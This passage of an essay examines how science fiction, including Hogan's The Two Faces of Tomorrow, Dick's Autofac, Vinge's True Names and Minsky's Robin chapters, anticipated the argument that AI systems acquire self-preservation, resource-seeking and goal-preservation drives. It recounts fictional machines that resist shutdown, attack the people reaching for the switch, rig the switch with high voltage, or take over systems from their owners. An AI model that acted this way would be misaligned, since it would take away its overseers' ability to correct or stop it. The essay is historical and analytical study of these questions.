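Hogan describes the Janus experiment carefully enough for a reader to criticise it as an experiment. In another chapter of the Baen Books text, the officials' arguments come down to whether the system can prevent people from deactivating it. The risks of letting TITAN grow are acceptable if the system can't, but not if it finds a way to make itself an "unpullable plug".

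Simply destroying the system would prove nothing. A machine that has never been threatened and has had no chance to discover that it is vulnerable would be absurdly easy to switch off. The experimenters want to see how well its defences develop once it has found out. Their procedure goes roughly as follows:

1. Switch off key parts of the system. This is the only way to draw its attention to the fact that people can.
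2. Switch them on again, because a machine that is off can't think about what has happened to it.
3. Let the system react. Its programming makes it mildly concerned and curious when it learns that it has been halted.
4. Repeat this, so that each interruption strengthens the reaction, until the system starts trying things to make the "discomfort" stop, like a dog with an itch.
5. Give it the means to defend itself, step up the attacks and see whether people can still shut it down.

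The interruptions represent harmless events on Earth, such as power cuts, that a computer might mistake for attacks if it already had a survival drive.

The second step is clever because it lets the machine discover that there is a switch to guard. A very capable machine might work out from a description of its own hardware that it could lose power. Hogan's machine has to learn this from experience, and he writes that the experimenters will let its reasoning abilities "figure out the implications". That phrase allows for means-end reasoning, since the machine could infer that the power may fail again, that people are cutting it off and that another route for the current would help.

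However, the machine's reason to care about being halted comes from the third step. Hogan says explicitly that it reacts to having been halted because of how Kim's group has programmed it. If they had programmed it to find interruptions pleasant, the same reasoning abilities would presumably have led it to look for more of them.

A machine without the survival instinct could also have come to protect itself. Suppose that a system's only goal is to do its work, that each interruption loses it 2% of a day's output, and that building a bypass for the power supply would lose it a one-time 5%. It should build the bypass only if it expects at least three more interruptions. After being switched off and on a few times, it would have good reason to expect more. An observer on Janus would see the system tolerate the first interruptions and then begin to protect itself, but couldn't tell from this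 whether the cause was Kim's instinct or the lost work.

### Wescott and the widget machine

Frank Wescott, a programmer with a talent for finding obscure bugs, thinks the project is a waste of money. He tells Dyer that if a machine's power runs through a hand-operated switch, the machine can't stop people from turning it off, and that they don't need an army and a private world to prove that. Dyer wants him on the team anyway, because he thinks people who all agree reinforce one another's prejudices.

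Hayes answers Wescott with a demonstration. Every wall panel on Janus contains a strip that carries both power and data, with small processors in the connectors. When people break connections, the system can route around the breaks, probably faster than they can make new ones. Hayes has set up a few of these panels in his laboratory to link a supervising computer to a machine that makes a small metal part every couple of seconds. He asks his colleagues to stop the machine.

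One of them pulls a cartridge out of the machine's processor, and the machine stops. A flying drone about six inches across comes out of a rack on the wall, puts in a new cartridge and returns. Wescott then takes over and disconnects the machine from its supervisor so that the supervisor can't diagnose the fault, but other drones inspect the machine, find the loose cable and reconnect it. He throws a cable into the trash, and the drones fit a new one. He unbolts and removes the main motor, and a drone like a small forklift fetches a spare. He puts an axe through the data strip, and another drone lays a new strip. He tries to jam the drones' radio signals, but the supervisor changes frequency faster than he can.

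He finally wins by deactivating the supervising computer. Hogan calls this a hollow victory, because in a network the size of TITAN any of thousands of computers could take its place.

The demonstration answers Wescott's objection without relying on what the machine wants. A manual switch guarantees control only if there is one power supply, one computer that matters, and no way to bypass the switch. If the work can move to another computer and the current can take another path, people have to find and break many things at once. Wescott retreats to the claim that people can always break a machine in ways that only people can repair. That is harder to refute, but Janus has an automatic factory that can make almost any part, so there are considerably fewer such ways there than in the laboratory.

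This setup also has no survival instinct; Kim's programs are running somewhere else. The supervisor is there to keep the parts coming, and it undoes every attempt to stop them. Hayes even says that it doesn't really matter what the parts are (they belong to a clutch bearing). A reader who knows Omohundro's paper could take that remark as a small example of the general claim that a machine with any job and the means to repair itself will be hard to stop.

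Hayes means only that the choice of product doesn't matter to his demonstration, and the resemblance is fairly shallow. The supervisor repairs faults because engineers gave it a repair routine. It doesn't look ahead or try to stop Wescott from causing the next fault, although he is standing there with an axe. When Hayes steps into the path of the first drone, it flies around him. A system that had identified Wescott as the cause of the missing parts would have acted against him. The supervisor doesn't protect itself either, which is how he beats it.

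Still, the scene undermines the assumption behind the project. The scientists believe the machine won't cause trouble unless they add an instinct, but Hayes has just shown them a machine that causes plenty of trouble without one. None of them comments on this. Dyer tells the group that the drones merely represent a future in which the system has more control over resources and itself, then moves on to weapons.

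### An experiment without a control

Dyer's design can answer his question, at least if the shutdown succeeds. The machine on Janus is more advanced than TITAN, has an instinct to survive and has had practice in defending itself, so if people can still shut it down, they should be able to shut down TITAN too. This assumes that an instinct that arose by accident wouldn't be stronger than Kim's, and that TITAN's successors wouldn't soon surpass the machine on Janus.

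People learn less if they lose, because they find out what a machine with a survival instinct can do but not whether TITAN is likely to get one. TC (1999) makes a similar complaint in a review also titled *The Two Faces of Tomorrow*, saying that the novel starts from the interesting question of whether an artificial intelligence could threaten humanity but turns into a fight with the machine too quickly to answer it.

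The experiment lacks a control. The scientists could have built a second system with the same abilities and the same work but without Kim's instinct, then switched it off and on in the same way. If it had remained indifferent, Hoestler would have had some evidence that intelligence alone doesn't produce a survival drive. If it had begun to protect its power supply anyway, the scientists would have learned that the work was enough to produce one. They could then have varied the work to see how general the effect was. An effect that held across many kinds of work would have been experimental support for the convergence argument. Nothing in Hogan's world prevented such a test. A second space station would have been expensive, but Kim could have started with the computers at Fort Vokes.

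Hoestler's remark about worst cases explains why nobody thinks of this. Once the officials agree to assume that the drive could arise, they no longer need to ask how. That is a reasonable way to plan for a disaster, but it removes from the plot the one question that Omohundro's paper answered.

### Is Spartacus defending itself or its work?

The scientists call the system on Janus Spartacus, after the gladiator who led a slave revolt against Rome. At first it runs the station well and life there is pleasant, according to Daily Kos. Then the experimenters begin to provoke it. Spartacus perceives the world in a way that is alien to humans, and only slowly becomes aware that something outside it is causing the interruptions. As it tries to carry out its functions and people try to block it, each side responds to the other until the worst-case scenarios begin to come true and people die. The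 description in Hogan's *Cyber Rogues* (2015), an omnibus that reprints the novel, mentions destroying the station as a last resort.

The story ends happily, against what Daily Kos calls nearly impossible odds. Tani doesn't reveal the ending but says that Hogan reaches his final twists through a series of logical steps. A peaceful outcome fits more than one account of Spartacus's motives. Spartacus could stop fighting because it has a survival instinct and no longer feels threatened, or because it cares only about its functions and people no longer interfere with them.

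Readers of the novel explain the survival drive differently. TC took the premise to be that anything intelligent will probably be self-aware, that self-awareness will probably bring a survival instinct, and that this instinct may lead the machine to remove threats such as humans. The publisher's blurb for the 1979 paperback, reproduced on the collector's catalogue page *Two Faces of Tomorrow*, likewise describes Spartacus as the first "genuinely self-aware" artificial intelligence. Tani describes the danger as a pattern of reactions that resembles a survival instinct and comes from too much automatic learning. In the Daily Kos summary, Spartacus's attempts to do its job lead to the fighting.

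The last of these readings brings Hogan close to Omohundro, and a fair amount supports it. Spartacus has a whole society to run, and every attack interferes with that. Rerouting power, replacing broken parts and moving work to another computer are things a conscientious manager would do with or without a wish to live. The widget machine behaves the same way and has no such wish. Even Dyer's cat and its fleas fit this reading, because a machine that looks for the most direct solution to a problem will eventually find that people are the problem.

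The scientists' words and actions count against this reading. Dyer proposes building in a survival instinct, and Kim's group writes the code. When the machine first reacts to being halted, Hogan attributes the reaction to that programming. Nobody plans to give TITAN such an instinct, but the characters fear that one could evolve. They never say that TITAN would need to stay on to do its work. The programmed instinct is enough to explain the resistance on Janus, even if that resistance may look like a by-product of the machine's work.

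The two readings lead to different responses to the imaginary task that can only be completed by shutting down. Suppose that Spartacus had to turn itself off for a day so that engineers could repair the station's power supply, and that the station would run better afterwards. A system that protected itself only for the sake of its work would agree at once. Spartacus would feel the itch that Kim gave it, because her programming responds to the interruption itself, not to any harm it does. Spartacus might still shut down, but it would have to overcome the itch first.

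Spartacus is therefore better read as having a built-in survival drive, which its reasoning then serves. Its defences are instrumental, and often ingenious, but they serve a goal that people gave it. HARLIE, the computer that makes himself indispensable in Gerrold's novel, also has a built-in wish to live, though his came from being modelled on humans. Clarke's HAL, by contrast, gave the importance of his mission as a reason for not letting the crew disconnect him, although he seems mostly to have been afraid.

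Hogan was also better placed than any of the earlier authors to make the general claim. Spartacus manages farms, factories, transport and communications, and Hayes's supervisor makes clutch parts. If survival helps with all of these jobs, a character could have reached the general claim just by noticing that the jobs had nothing else in common. The novel also reached many readers who might have noticed this themselves. Author Wars' *The Two Faces of Tomorrow* lists it as a nominee for the Locus Poll Award for best science fiction novel, and PaperBackSwap's *The Two Faces Of Tomorrow* lists an edition credited jointly to Hogan and Yukinobu Hoshino, a Japanese comics artist. Tani, who read the novel at university and later did research at the electronics company NEC, recommends it to young computer scientists. He found it exhilarating to follow Dyer's logical explanations of how to design the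 experiment and why building in the survival instinct would save time.

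## Did fiction anticipate the drives for resources, goal preservation and self-improvement?

Omohundro's chess robot guards its off-switch, but it also acquires resources, improves itself and protects its goal from tampering, all in order to play chess. Some of the machines discussed so far behave similarly. Williamson's humanoids take over people's property, and Colossus seizes control of governments and won't let anyone alter its program. A few other stories centre on a machine's growth or consumption.

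By a drive to gather resources, Omohundro meant something like a chess robot taking copper to build itself more processors. A robot built to mine copper is easily mistaken for an example of this drive, but it takes copper because that is its job, so we learn nothing from it about robots with other jobs.

### The factories in "Autofac"

Philip K. Dick published *Autofac* in *Galaxy Science Fiction* in November 1955. Early in a world war, a network of automatic factories took over supplying the population and was given first claim on raw materials. Five years later the war is over, and nobody left alive knows how to give the factories new orders. They keep delivering food, clothes and razor blades, and they have already used up half a dozen basic minerals.

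A man called O'Neill and two others smash a shipment to get the network's attention, but the truck unloads an identical one. They then reject some milk as "thoroughly pizzled", a phrase O'Neill made up, and the factory sends a talking machine to find out what it means. O'Neill tells the machine that people want to run things themselves. It answers that the network will shut down once its production merely duplicates outside production, and that there is currently no outside production.

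The factories have a rule for stopping, but the settlers can't satisfy it. There are no cows left, the network controls all the equipment for making synthetic milk, and its search teams carry off the metal people would need to build their own. One of O'Neill's companions blames the network's designers for this situation, and nothing suggests that the factories created it on purpose.

O'Neill calls the factories "raw material-tropic", as if they grew towards metal the way Butler's potato grew towards the light. But they seem to collect materials only to make things. When crews from two factories meet at a mine, they ignore each other, probably because they are looking for different substances. O'Neill works out from the settlements' unfilled orders that the Detroit and Pittsburgh factories are both short of tungsten. He leaves a heap of it the same distance from each, and their machines fight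 over it.

In this 1955 story, the network even justifies protecting its equipment and supplies by appealing to its task. After the settlers smash the talking machine, its replacement tells them that such destruction is bad for human interests, that raw materials are dangerously low, and that what remains should go into consumer goods. However, it objects only to waste, and doesn't argue that the network must survive because nobody else can supply people.

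The war over the tungsten is harder to explain as a means to production. The factories suspend all deliveries and spend over a year destroying one another. If the heap is worth 1 to each factory, sharing it gives each 0.5. Fighting with an even chance of winning gives an expected 0.5 minus the damage, so two factories that could make a deal would share. Dick describes them as blind and mechanical, "in the grip of inflexible directives". They keep obeying the directive to collect materials even when doing so prevents them from supplying anyone, which looks more like a built-in drive than a calculation.

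At the end of the story, a flying bomb from San Francisco wrecks the Kansas City factory, but a sealed level at the bottom keeps working. It fires out pellets full of microscopic machinery, which start building miniature copies of the factory. History of Information's *One of the First Fictional Depictions of Autonomous Machine Self-Replication* suggests that the mathematician John von Neumann's theory of self-reproducing automata (1948) may have influenced Dick. According to the essay *I'm Sterile—but My Robot's Not*, a machine in that theory can reproduce only if it carries a blueprint of itself and a way to copy the blueprint.

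The pellets also illustrate one of Bostrom's limits on self-preservation, which is that an agent able to copy itself may not need any particular copy. The Kansas City factory can lose its building and continue its work elsewhere. But O'Neill describes the hidden level as "set to continue after the rest is gone", so it seems the designers built in reproduction too.

### What the berserkers need

Berserkers are spacefaring war machines that outlived both sides in an ancient interstellar war and still obey an order to destroy all life. Saberhagen (1963) introduced them in *Without a Thought* with a machine nearly as wide as New Jersey that can reduce a planet's surface to dust and steam in two days. SF Encyclopedia's *Berserkers* identifies an earlier machine of the same kind, also left over from a long-past war, in Theodore Sturgeon's "There Is No Defense" (1948).

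That first berserker doesn't gather anything, and it doesn't try to repair the Manhattan-sized holes left by earlier battles. But it is careful. It challenges Del Murray, who is in a small ship, to a simplified game of checkers instead of crushing the ship, and uses the game to find out whether its mind-weapon has stopped him from thinking. Saberhagen writes that it can sense its accumulated damage, and that centuries of fighting may have taught it to be wary.

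Saberhagen could have derived this caution from the berserker's order, but he leaves readers to work out the connection. Only three men stand between the machine and several colonised planets, so being destroyed in order to kill them would work against its aim of causing as many deaths as possible.

Resources matter more later in the series, which includes asteroid-sized automated bases that build and repair berserkers. In Saberhagen's story *Wings Out of Shadow*, berserkers are chasing a ship that carries a large part of a planet's population. They capture its escort and find nine small fighters on board. Because they have suffered heavy losses, they decide to send the fighters ahead of their own forces to take the first blows. They have Greenleaf, a human collaborator, prepare the fighters. He expects the berserkers to kill him once he is no longer useful.

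Here the berserkers clearly gather resources as a means to their task. They don't collect fighters for their own sake, and keeping Greenleaf alive goes directly against their order. They do it because he can help them kill many more people. Neither an instinct to collect things nor hatred of life would explain this.

But the berserkers' final goal is to destroy all life, which limits what they can show about convergence. A reader could reasonably conclude that nobody should build a doomsday machine, yet not worry about a berserker's computer running a dairy. Omohundro and Bostrom argued that a machine with a harmless goal like that might also be dangerous.

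### A computer with one question left

Asimov's "The Last Question" (1956) is about a machine whose growth is harmless. In 2061, two technicians ask Multivac, a giant computer, whether people will ever be able to reverse entropy, the gradual running down of the universe. Multivac replies that it doesn't have enough data to give a meaningful answer. Over billions of years, people ask its successors the same question and get the same reply.

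Multivac adjusts and corrects itself because no human could do it quickly or well enough. Much later, each version of the computer spends a million years or more gathering the data to design a better one, then passes on everything it knows. When the stars are dying, humanity tells the computer, now called the Cosmic AC, to collect more data, and it answers that it has been doing so for a hundred billion years.

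In Asimov's "The Last Question", self-improvement, data-gathering and survival are all means to answering questions. By the end, the stars have gone out, the last human minds have merged with the computer, and it has answered every question except how to reverse entropy. Asimov writes that it can't let its consciousness go until it has answered that one too. A survival instinct wouldn't depend on whether a question had been answered. Earlier versions also give way to their successors without a struggle, which makes sense if their only goal is to find answers, because a better computer will find them sooner. When the last computer discovers how to reverse entropy, nobody is left to tell, so it demonstrates the answer by creating light.

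The growth is benign mainly because Asimov's Cosmic AC exists outside ordinary space and consists of neither matter nor energy, so it never competes with people for anything. But the people in the story consume without limit, becoming immortal, filling galaxy after galaxy and using more energy each century. In Minsky's example, the machine has a similarly abstract goal, proving the Riemann hypothesis, but its computing power has to come from the planet people live on.

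Nobody in the story tries to switch the computer off, either. If a government had tried to in 2061, Multivac would have had a reason to object, since it couldn't answer questions while it was off. Asimov had written such a scene for the Machines six years earlier, in "The Evitable Conflict".

### What the Mailman was built to do

SF Encyclopedia lists several earlier computers that grow, most of which become self-aware as a result. In Robert Heinlein's *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress* (1966), people keep extending a computer to handle extra tasks until it wakes up. Domino, in Algis Budrys's *Michaelmas* (1976), starts as a program for getting free phone calls and becomes a self-aware overseer of the world's networks. These plots explain how a machine might develop a mind, but not why a machine with a goal would try to become more powerful.

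Vernor Vinge's novella *True Names* (1981) comes closer. Government agents blackmail a hacker, Roger Pollack, into hunting a figure called the Mailman. The Mailman has been secretly rewriting the programs that the government uses to allocate resources and interpret the law. The agents can check only the older departments, where about 30% of these programs show tampering. They assume he is a person with a political cause. One clue that they may be wrong is that he always takes hours or days to reply.

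Pollack and another hacker, Erythrina, destroy the Mailman, and she later works out what he was. About ten years earlier, a team at the National Security Agency had tried to automate the protection of computer systems. They wrote a small program, a kernel, to live inside a large system and slowly gain power and awareness, regardless of its operators' policies or mistakes. Their managers cancelled the project, but Erythrina thinks somebody left a copy running. The Mailman answered slowly because the program needed hours of computing for every few seconds of self-awareness.

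Erythrina thinks the Mailman was "only doing what he had been designed to do". He was protecting the system from everyone, including its owners. She suspects that he would eventually have used nuclear blackmail against the rest of the world. An owner can damage a system as badly as an intruder can, so a program designed to protect it has a reason to take control from both. His takeover can therefore be derived from his task, much as Colossus's can.

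The Mailman grows because the programmers wrote growth into the kernel, and Vinge doesn't suggest that a protection program without this feature would have developed it. Erythrina also mentions that the networks the Mailman lived in were becoming more powerful, which would have made him stronger even if he had done nothing to improve himself.

Erythrina's own plans are the clearest evidence that the growth doesn't depend on the goal. She is really an old woman in failing health, and she has adapted the kernel to accept any personality. She is gradually transferring her own into it so that she can live on after her body dies. The kernel that made the Mailman a tyrant will give her similar powers, and Pollack is relieved that she is the one who will have them. He reflects that humanity's future now depends on the goodwill of one or two people.

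This is close to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, since the power comes from the kernel and the aims come from whoever is inside it. None of the other stories comes as close to the idea that very different goals would lead to the same growth. But in Vinge's version the goals don't cause the growth. Erythrina's kernel would keep growing even if she wanted a quiet life, whereas Bostrom's agent seeks more power because power helps it achieve its goals.

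### Refusing a new purpose

In Bostrom's sense, a machine preserves its goal when it resists a change because its later self would no longer pursue that goal. This is easy to confuse with survival, because people in stories usually threaten to reprogram a machine and to shut it down at the same time. It is also easy to confuse with rigidity. A washing machine can't be instructed to bake bread, but only because it wasn't built to take such instructions.

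The factories in "Autofac" are mostly rigid. When O'Neill rejects the milk, the talking machine tells him that its original instructions describe milk as essential to the human diet. He says the settlers would rather go without it for now, and the machine replies that this is contrary to its tapes. It judges his request by the instructions he is trying to change, as a goal-preserving machine would. But it doesn't need to predict what a factory with new instructions would do, because O'Neill can't give it any. He once shorted out the Chicago factory's fence and stole some of its data tapes. The factory immediately built a better fence, but Dick doesn't suggest it did so to avoid being reprogrammed.

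The Mailman's programmers intended their kernel to keep developing regardless of what its operators decided. That gave it some protection against a change of plan, but the programmers had supplied the reason. Noessel's survey of film and television also includes machines that resist changes to their goals, but it doesn't record why.

Another of Saberhagen's berserker stories has an almost perfect set-up for goal preservation. In *Some Events At the Templar Radiant*, a scientist called Sabel secretly restores parts of a wrecked berserker to get astronomical observations stored in its memory. The berserker offers to trade information for lives to destroy, but refuses a laboratory animal and demands a human being. While they argue, Sabel's instruments measure how its brain works. He then switches it off and has his computers look for a way to remove its lethal purpose while leaving its memory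 and intelligence intact.

A machine that only wanted to survive could welcome this plan, because it would stay in working order and Sabel would have less reason to keep it switched off. A machine with a goal to preserve would strongly oppose it. The berserker could have reasoned that a harmless version of itself would never kill anyone again, and tried to prevent the change for that reason alone. But when Sabel first questions it, he doesn't tell it his plan, and it talks only about the next life it can take.

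It also bargains rather badly. A patient berserker would have given Sabel his observations without asking for anything in return, won his trust and waited for a chance to escape. By demanding a human life at once, it gets nothing and gives him a reason to try to change its purpose.

### Several drives from one task

Fiction has clear precedents for gathering resources as a means to something else, most plainly in the berserkers' use of captured ships and collaborators. "The Last Question" is a clear precedent for self-improvement. None of the stories discussed here clearly shows an AI preserving its goals for the reason Bostrom gave.

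"The Last Question" also comes closest to deriving several drives from a single task. The computer keeps existing, gathers data and builds better versions of itself because it has a question to answer. In "Autofac", the talking machine briefly connects protecting equipment with the supply of materials, but the factories' later behaviour contradicts what it says. In "True Names", protecting the system explains why the Mailman takes control, but not why he grows.

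Asimov's computer can also answer questions about anything, so he could easily have pointed out that it would need to survive and improve itself no matter what people asked. He didn't make this general claim, and his story gave readers little reason to worry, because the computer never has to choose between finding its answer and leaving people the things they need.

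## Did the researchers who made the argument take it from fiction?

In early warnings about machines taking control, Alan Turing cited a novel in 1951, Norbert Wiener retold a folk tale in 1960, and Marvin Minsky listed four works of science fiction in 1984. These references alone don't show that the convergence argument came from fiction, because researchers can cite a story for a different idea or to illustrate something they already believe.

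### Turing, Wiener and Good

In a 1951 talk in Manchester, "Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory", Turing predicted that thinking machines would soon outstrip people. He said they wouldn't die, they could sharpen their wits by talking to one another, and at some stage we should expect them to take control in the way Butler's *Erewhon* mentions.

Turing took only the outcome from Butler, that machines would take control. He expected this because they would think better than people, and he gave them no goal that a shutdown would frustrate. In a BBC talk the same year, "Can Digital Computers Think?", he considered keeping machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments. He worried that people would still feel humbled as a species, not that the machines might resist being turned off.

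Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), relied on fiction more heavily. In "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation", published in *Science* in 1960, he retold the story of the sorcerer's apprentice, who enchants a broom to fetch water and can't make it stop. Wiener wrote that if the boy had needed to look up the right spell in his master's library, he might have drowned before finding it. He compared this to a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt before he realises he should have halted production months earlier. He also used W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", in which a talisman grants wishes with horrible consequences.

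Wiener concluded that people had better be sure the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really want. This is the moral of the tales, so fiction's influence on this point is about as well documented as it could be. But that influence extends only to the half of Omohundro's argument about goals that leave out what people care about. In Wiener's example, the factory owner acts too late, without the factory locking him out.

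The statistician I. J. Good came closer to crediting science fiction with raising the problem of control. In "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine" (1965), he argued that a machine cleverer than any person could design still better machines, setting off an "intelligence explosion". The first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Good found it curious that people seldom made this point outside science fiction, and added that "it is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously."

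So Good thought that fiction had raised the problem of control before he did, though he named no story in that passage. His idea of an intelligence explosion had another source. According to the documentary filmmaker James Barrat in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, Good told an interviewer in 1996 that he wrote the paper after studying artificial neural networks. IBM had asked him in 1960 to evaluate the Perceptron, an early network that learned to recognise simple patterns, and he gave the first talks that led to the paper in 1962.

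Good's 1965 paper opened by claiming that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early. In a 1998 biographical note that Barrat found, Good suspected that "survival" should be replaced by "extinction", because international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over. This explanation is closer to Butler's competing manufacturers than to a robot with its own reason to resist.

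In their work on *2001*, Good and Minsky mostly brought ideas from research to the fiction. Good had published his paper three years before the film came out. In Clarke's novel, "Minsky and Good" show in the 1980s how neural networks could be generated automatically. Both men knew the story of HAL, and Minsky later wrote about it.

### Minsky's afterword to "True Names"

Minsky discussed fiction and machine goals together in an afterword to Vinge's novella *True Names*, which exists in at least three wordings. Luke Muehlhauser's *Minsky on AI risk in the 80s and 90s* quotes the original and dates it to 1983. Two online versions carry the date 1 October 1984: *"Society of Mind" version of epilogue to Vernor Vinge's novel, "True Names"* (Minsky, 1984) and *Afterword to Vernor Vinge's novel, True Names* (Minsky, 1984), which he later revised considerably.

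Most of the afterword is about how people use things they don't understand, including their own minds. The machines come in when Minsky predicts the end of programming as people knew it. Users would express their intentions through gestures and examples, and enormous programs would work out what they meant and write the code. He saw three risks in this:

1. **Leaving the means to a servant.** The more methods we allow it, the more likely we are to discover too late that it misinterpreted our goals. Minsky's examples are Faust, the sorcerer's apprentice and "The Monkey's Paw", and Wiener had used the last two in 1960.
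2. **Deceiving ourselves.** We like to think that we know what we want and merely have trouble expressing it. Minsky thought our wishes were too mixed for that.
3. **Building programs that grow.** People will be tempted to design goal-achieving programs that make themselves increasingly powerful through learning and "self-evolution". They will do it partly to avoid the effort of working out their own desires. (Offered three wishes by a genie, Minsky suggests, you might first ask what you want most.) It would then take only "the slightest accident of careless design" for the machines to put their goals ahead of ours.

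The third risk differs from Omohundro's argument, though the two are easy to confuse. In Minsky's version the programmers write the growth into the program, as they do in "True Names", whereas Omohundro derived it from the goal. Minsky also required an accident, however slight, before the machine's goals came ahead of people's. He didn't mention anyone trying to switch the machine off.

He then gave four examples from fiction, and his summaries don't always match the stories.

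| Story | The machine's motive, according to Minsky | The motive in the story |
|---|---|---|
| "With Folded Hands" | To protect us from ourselves | Much the same: the humanoids must guard people from harm |
| *Colossus* | To save us from an unsuspected enemy | To prevent war; Minsky may have been thinking of the Martians in the sequels |
| *2001* | HAL decides that we can't properly appreciate the mission | In the novel, guilt over a secret and dread of disconnection |
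| "True Names" | The Mailman has ambitious motives of its own | Erythrina thinks it was doing what its designers built it to do |

Four machines with different motives all end up overruling people. A reader looking for convergence might explain this by noting that each machine can pursue its purpose better once people are out of the way. Minsky blamed careless design. He stated the risk first and then used the stories to show several ways a machine's goals could come before ours, so they read as illustrations. Readers would also expect some science fiction in an afterword to a science fiction story.

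The afterword contains one general statement about instrumental goals, but it concerns people. In the revised text, Minsky writes that we value knowledge because it tells us how to gain "whichever ends we seek", and that we may first need to gain more and more of it. This is Bostrom's point about cognitive enhancement, stated for any goal. Minsky made this point while discussing consciousness and didn't apply it to the programs that worried him.

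Two later histories of AI safety accurately credit these works with ideas other than machine self-protection. Muehlhauser's (2012) timeline lists "With Folded Hands" under the fragility of human values and "perverse instantiation", Bostrom's name for fulfilling a goal in a way its makers never intended. Alignment Forum's *History of AI Risk Thought* credits Minsky in 1984 with the worry that we might struggle to make AI do what we want because we can't express our true desires.

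### The Riemann hypothesis and perfect chess

Neither online version of the afterword mentions the Riemann hypothesis. Many people, including Turner and his co-authors, credit Minsky with the example, but it is hard to trace to anything he wrote. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, reports that Minsky "once suggested" that a program working on the problem might take over the Earth's resources. LessWrong's *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe* says only that the idea "possibly originates" with him in slightly different words, and gives no source.

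There is better evidence for a version about chess. Muehlhauser quotes *MDL Intelligence Distillation* (2015), in which Eric Drexler, best known for his work on nanotechnology, recalls a conversation with Minsky from around 1990. Minsky remarked that converting the resources of the universe into computers could be a subgoal for a machine trying to play perfect chess, just as the enormous task of learning a language is a subgoal for an infant trying to get a drink of water.

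The comparison with the infant explains how a small goal can justify a huge undertaking. Chess suits the machine example because there are vastly more possible games than atoms in the observable universe, so a machine trying to search them all could always use another computer. A machine built only to beat the local champion could stop much sooner.

Muehlhauser presents the remark as the now-standard argument that gathering resources is a natural subgoal of almost any final goal, but the recollection applies the point about resources only to chess. It was also written down about 25 years later. But Drexler (2018) mentions in *Reframing Superintelligence* that Minsky chaired his doctoral committee, so the two men had occasion to talk. Minsky also wrote about a chess-playing robot with dangerous subgoals not long after the remark, which makes the recollection more credible.

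Minsky had probably reasoned by about 1990 that a harmless task could give an AI a drive for resources, but it is uncertain whether his example was the Riemann hypothesis. He may have used both examples, or someone may have replaced one hard mathematical task with another when repeating the story. Drexler remembers the remark as a point about hierarchies of goals, and in his account Minsky used an infant as a comparison and mentioned no novel or film.

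### A robot that wouldn't stop playing chess

In 1992 Minsky and the science fiction writer Harry Harrison published a novel, *The Turing Option*, about a programmer called Brian who builds a humanlike AI. Harrison and the publisher's editor cut two of Minsky's chapters because they thought the material would slow the story. Minsky (1992) later released them with an introduction, in which he says he came to agree. The two chapters contain the clearest case of derived self-preservation in the fiction discussed so far.

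Brian's robot, Robin, is playing chess against his colleague Ben and keeps getting stuck. A supervising program detects that the game has stopped and gives Robin a new top-level goal of preventing anything from interfering with chess. Robin tries to imagine every possible obstacle. When Brian reaches for the shutdown switch, Robin shoves him away with a hand made of thousands of tiny fingers, which cut his arm. Ben works out that Robin did it because being turned off "would have kept it from playing chess". Brian turns Robin off on his second attempt, but only because Robin is so busy creating more self-defence programs that it can barely move.

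Ben suggests Asimov's First Law, so Brian installs a censor that blocks any action that might injure someone. Robin welds a metal plate over the switch, then wires the switch to a high-voltage line. The censor would have blocked the wiring if the switch were uncovered, but with the plate in place it no longer classifies the switch as dangerous. Brian makes the censor smarter, and it then makes Robin weld every hard object in the laboratory into a single mass so that nobody can use one as a club.

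Finally, Robin refuses to tell Ben what it has discovered about a robbery, in case the answer upsets him. Ben says he will suffer more if he isn't told. Robin can't resolve the conflict, so it deletes the file, then other files that might cause pain, and then all of them.

At this stage Robin has no emotions. It fights to stay on when its goal is chess and erases itself when its goal is to spare people pain, as it should if its self-preservation is derived from its goal. Ben then proposes adding Asimov's Third Law, but Brian says simple commandments don't work on a machine this smart. He copies instincts from his own brain instead, and Robin learns to avoid open windows and electric outlets because they hurt. When Brian later wants to erase Robin's memory and restore a backup, Robin says it would "hate" that. By then its reason to survive is built in, and perhaps felt, rather than derived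 from another goal.

Minsky's chapters also come close to the idea of goal preservation. Robin stops learning because new knowledge might change its goals so much that everything it now considers good would seem bad. Bostrom's agent would object to such a change because it would no longer pursue its present goals. Robin gives a more human reason, that it would no longer be itself and the change might amount to suicide. Robin also admits that it has hardly any values to protect.

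A psychiatrist then asks whether Robin's good manners and interest in psychology come from a wish for love or power. Robin says they are only subgoals, because problems are easier to solve when people cooperate, or at least don't interfere, and when one already knows how to solve them. This reasoning about cooperation and knowledge applies to any problem Robin is given. Minsky doesn't extend it to survival, though the scene with the switch contains everything he needed to do so.

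Fiction influenced him when he wrote these chapters. He says he would have liked to show the drafts to Asimov, who was by then too ill, because they dealt with the same problems as Asimov's stories. But Robin describes its thinking as listing the differences between the present situation and a goal, then removing them one at a time. AI researchers had been writing programs that worked this way since the 1950s, so he was putting his own field's theory of goals and subgoals into a story.

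### Yudkowsky's convergent subgoals

Eliezer Yudkowsky stated the general claim in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), six years before Omohundro. Yudkowsky wrote the text for the Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He called final goals "supergoals" and instrumental goals "subgoals", and wrote that some subgoals are "convergent across multiple possible supergoals" and will appear even if nobody designs them.

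He treated survival as a by-product. A typical goal system needs the future to contain something effective that shares its goals, whether or not that is the system itself. A machine with identical goals that had just arrived from another star would do just as well. Staying alive is a simple way to make sure such a thing exists. He also listed self-enhancement, curiosity, preserving the current supergoals, and turning all the matter in the solar system, including human bodies, into computing hardware.

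Yudkowsky also noted exceptions, including tasks that a machine can finish for good and the goal of ending itself. For his text, the answer to every question in the test applied to the stories is yes.

He was much less alarmed than Omohundro and wrote that convergent subgoals are "not a killer problem". He thought an AI whose supergoal was to be friendly to people would see that dismantling people would defeat that goal. He described the Riemann scenario as one of the failures people most often asked about, and thought it would take extraordinary recklessness to make the proof an AI's only supergoal. When he discussed the example, he did not credit it to anyone.

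Yudkowsky mentions fiction often, usually to disagree with it. His preface traces stories about wars between humans and AIs to the social instincts that evolution gave their authors. He calls Asimov's idea of laws that can't be removed from a robot's brain a "pipe dream". He complains about stories in which any sufficiently complex system spontaneously becomes self-aware, and says anyone who predicts this should explain how it would happen. He then considers possible mechanisms, and the first concrete one is convergent subgoals.

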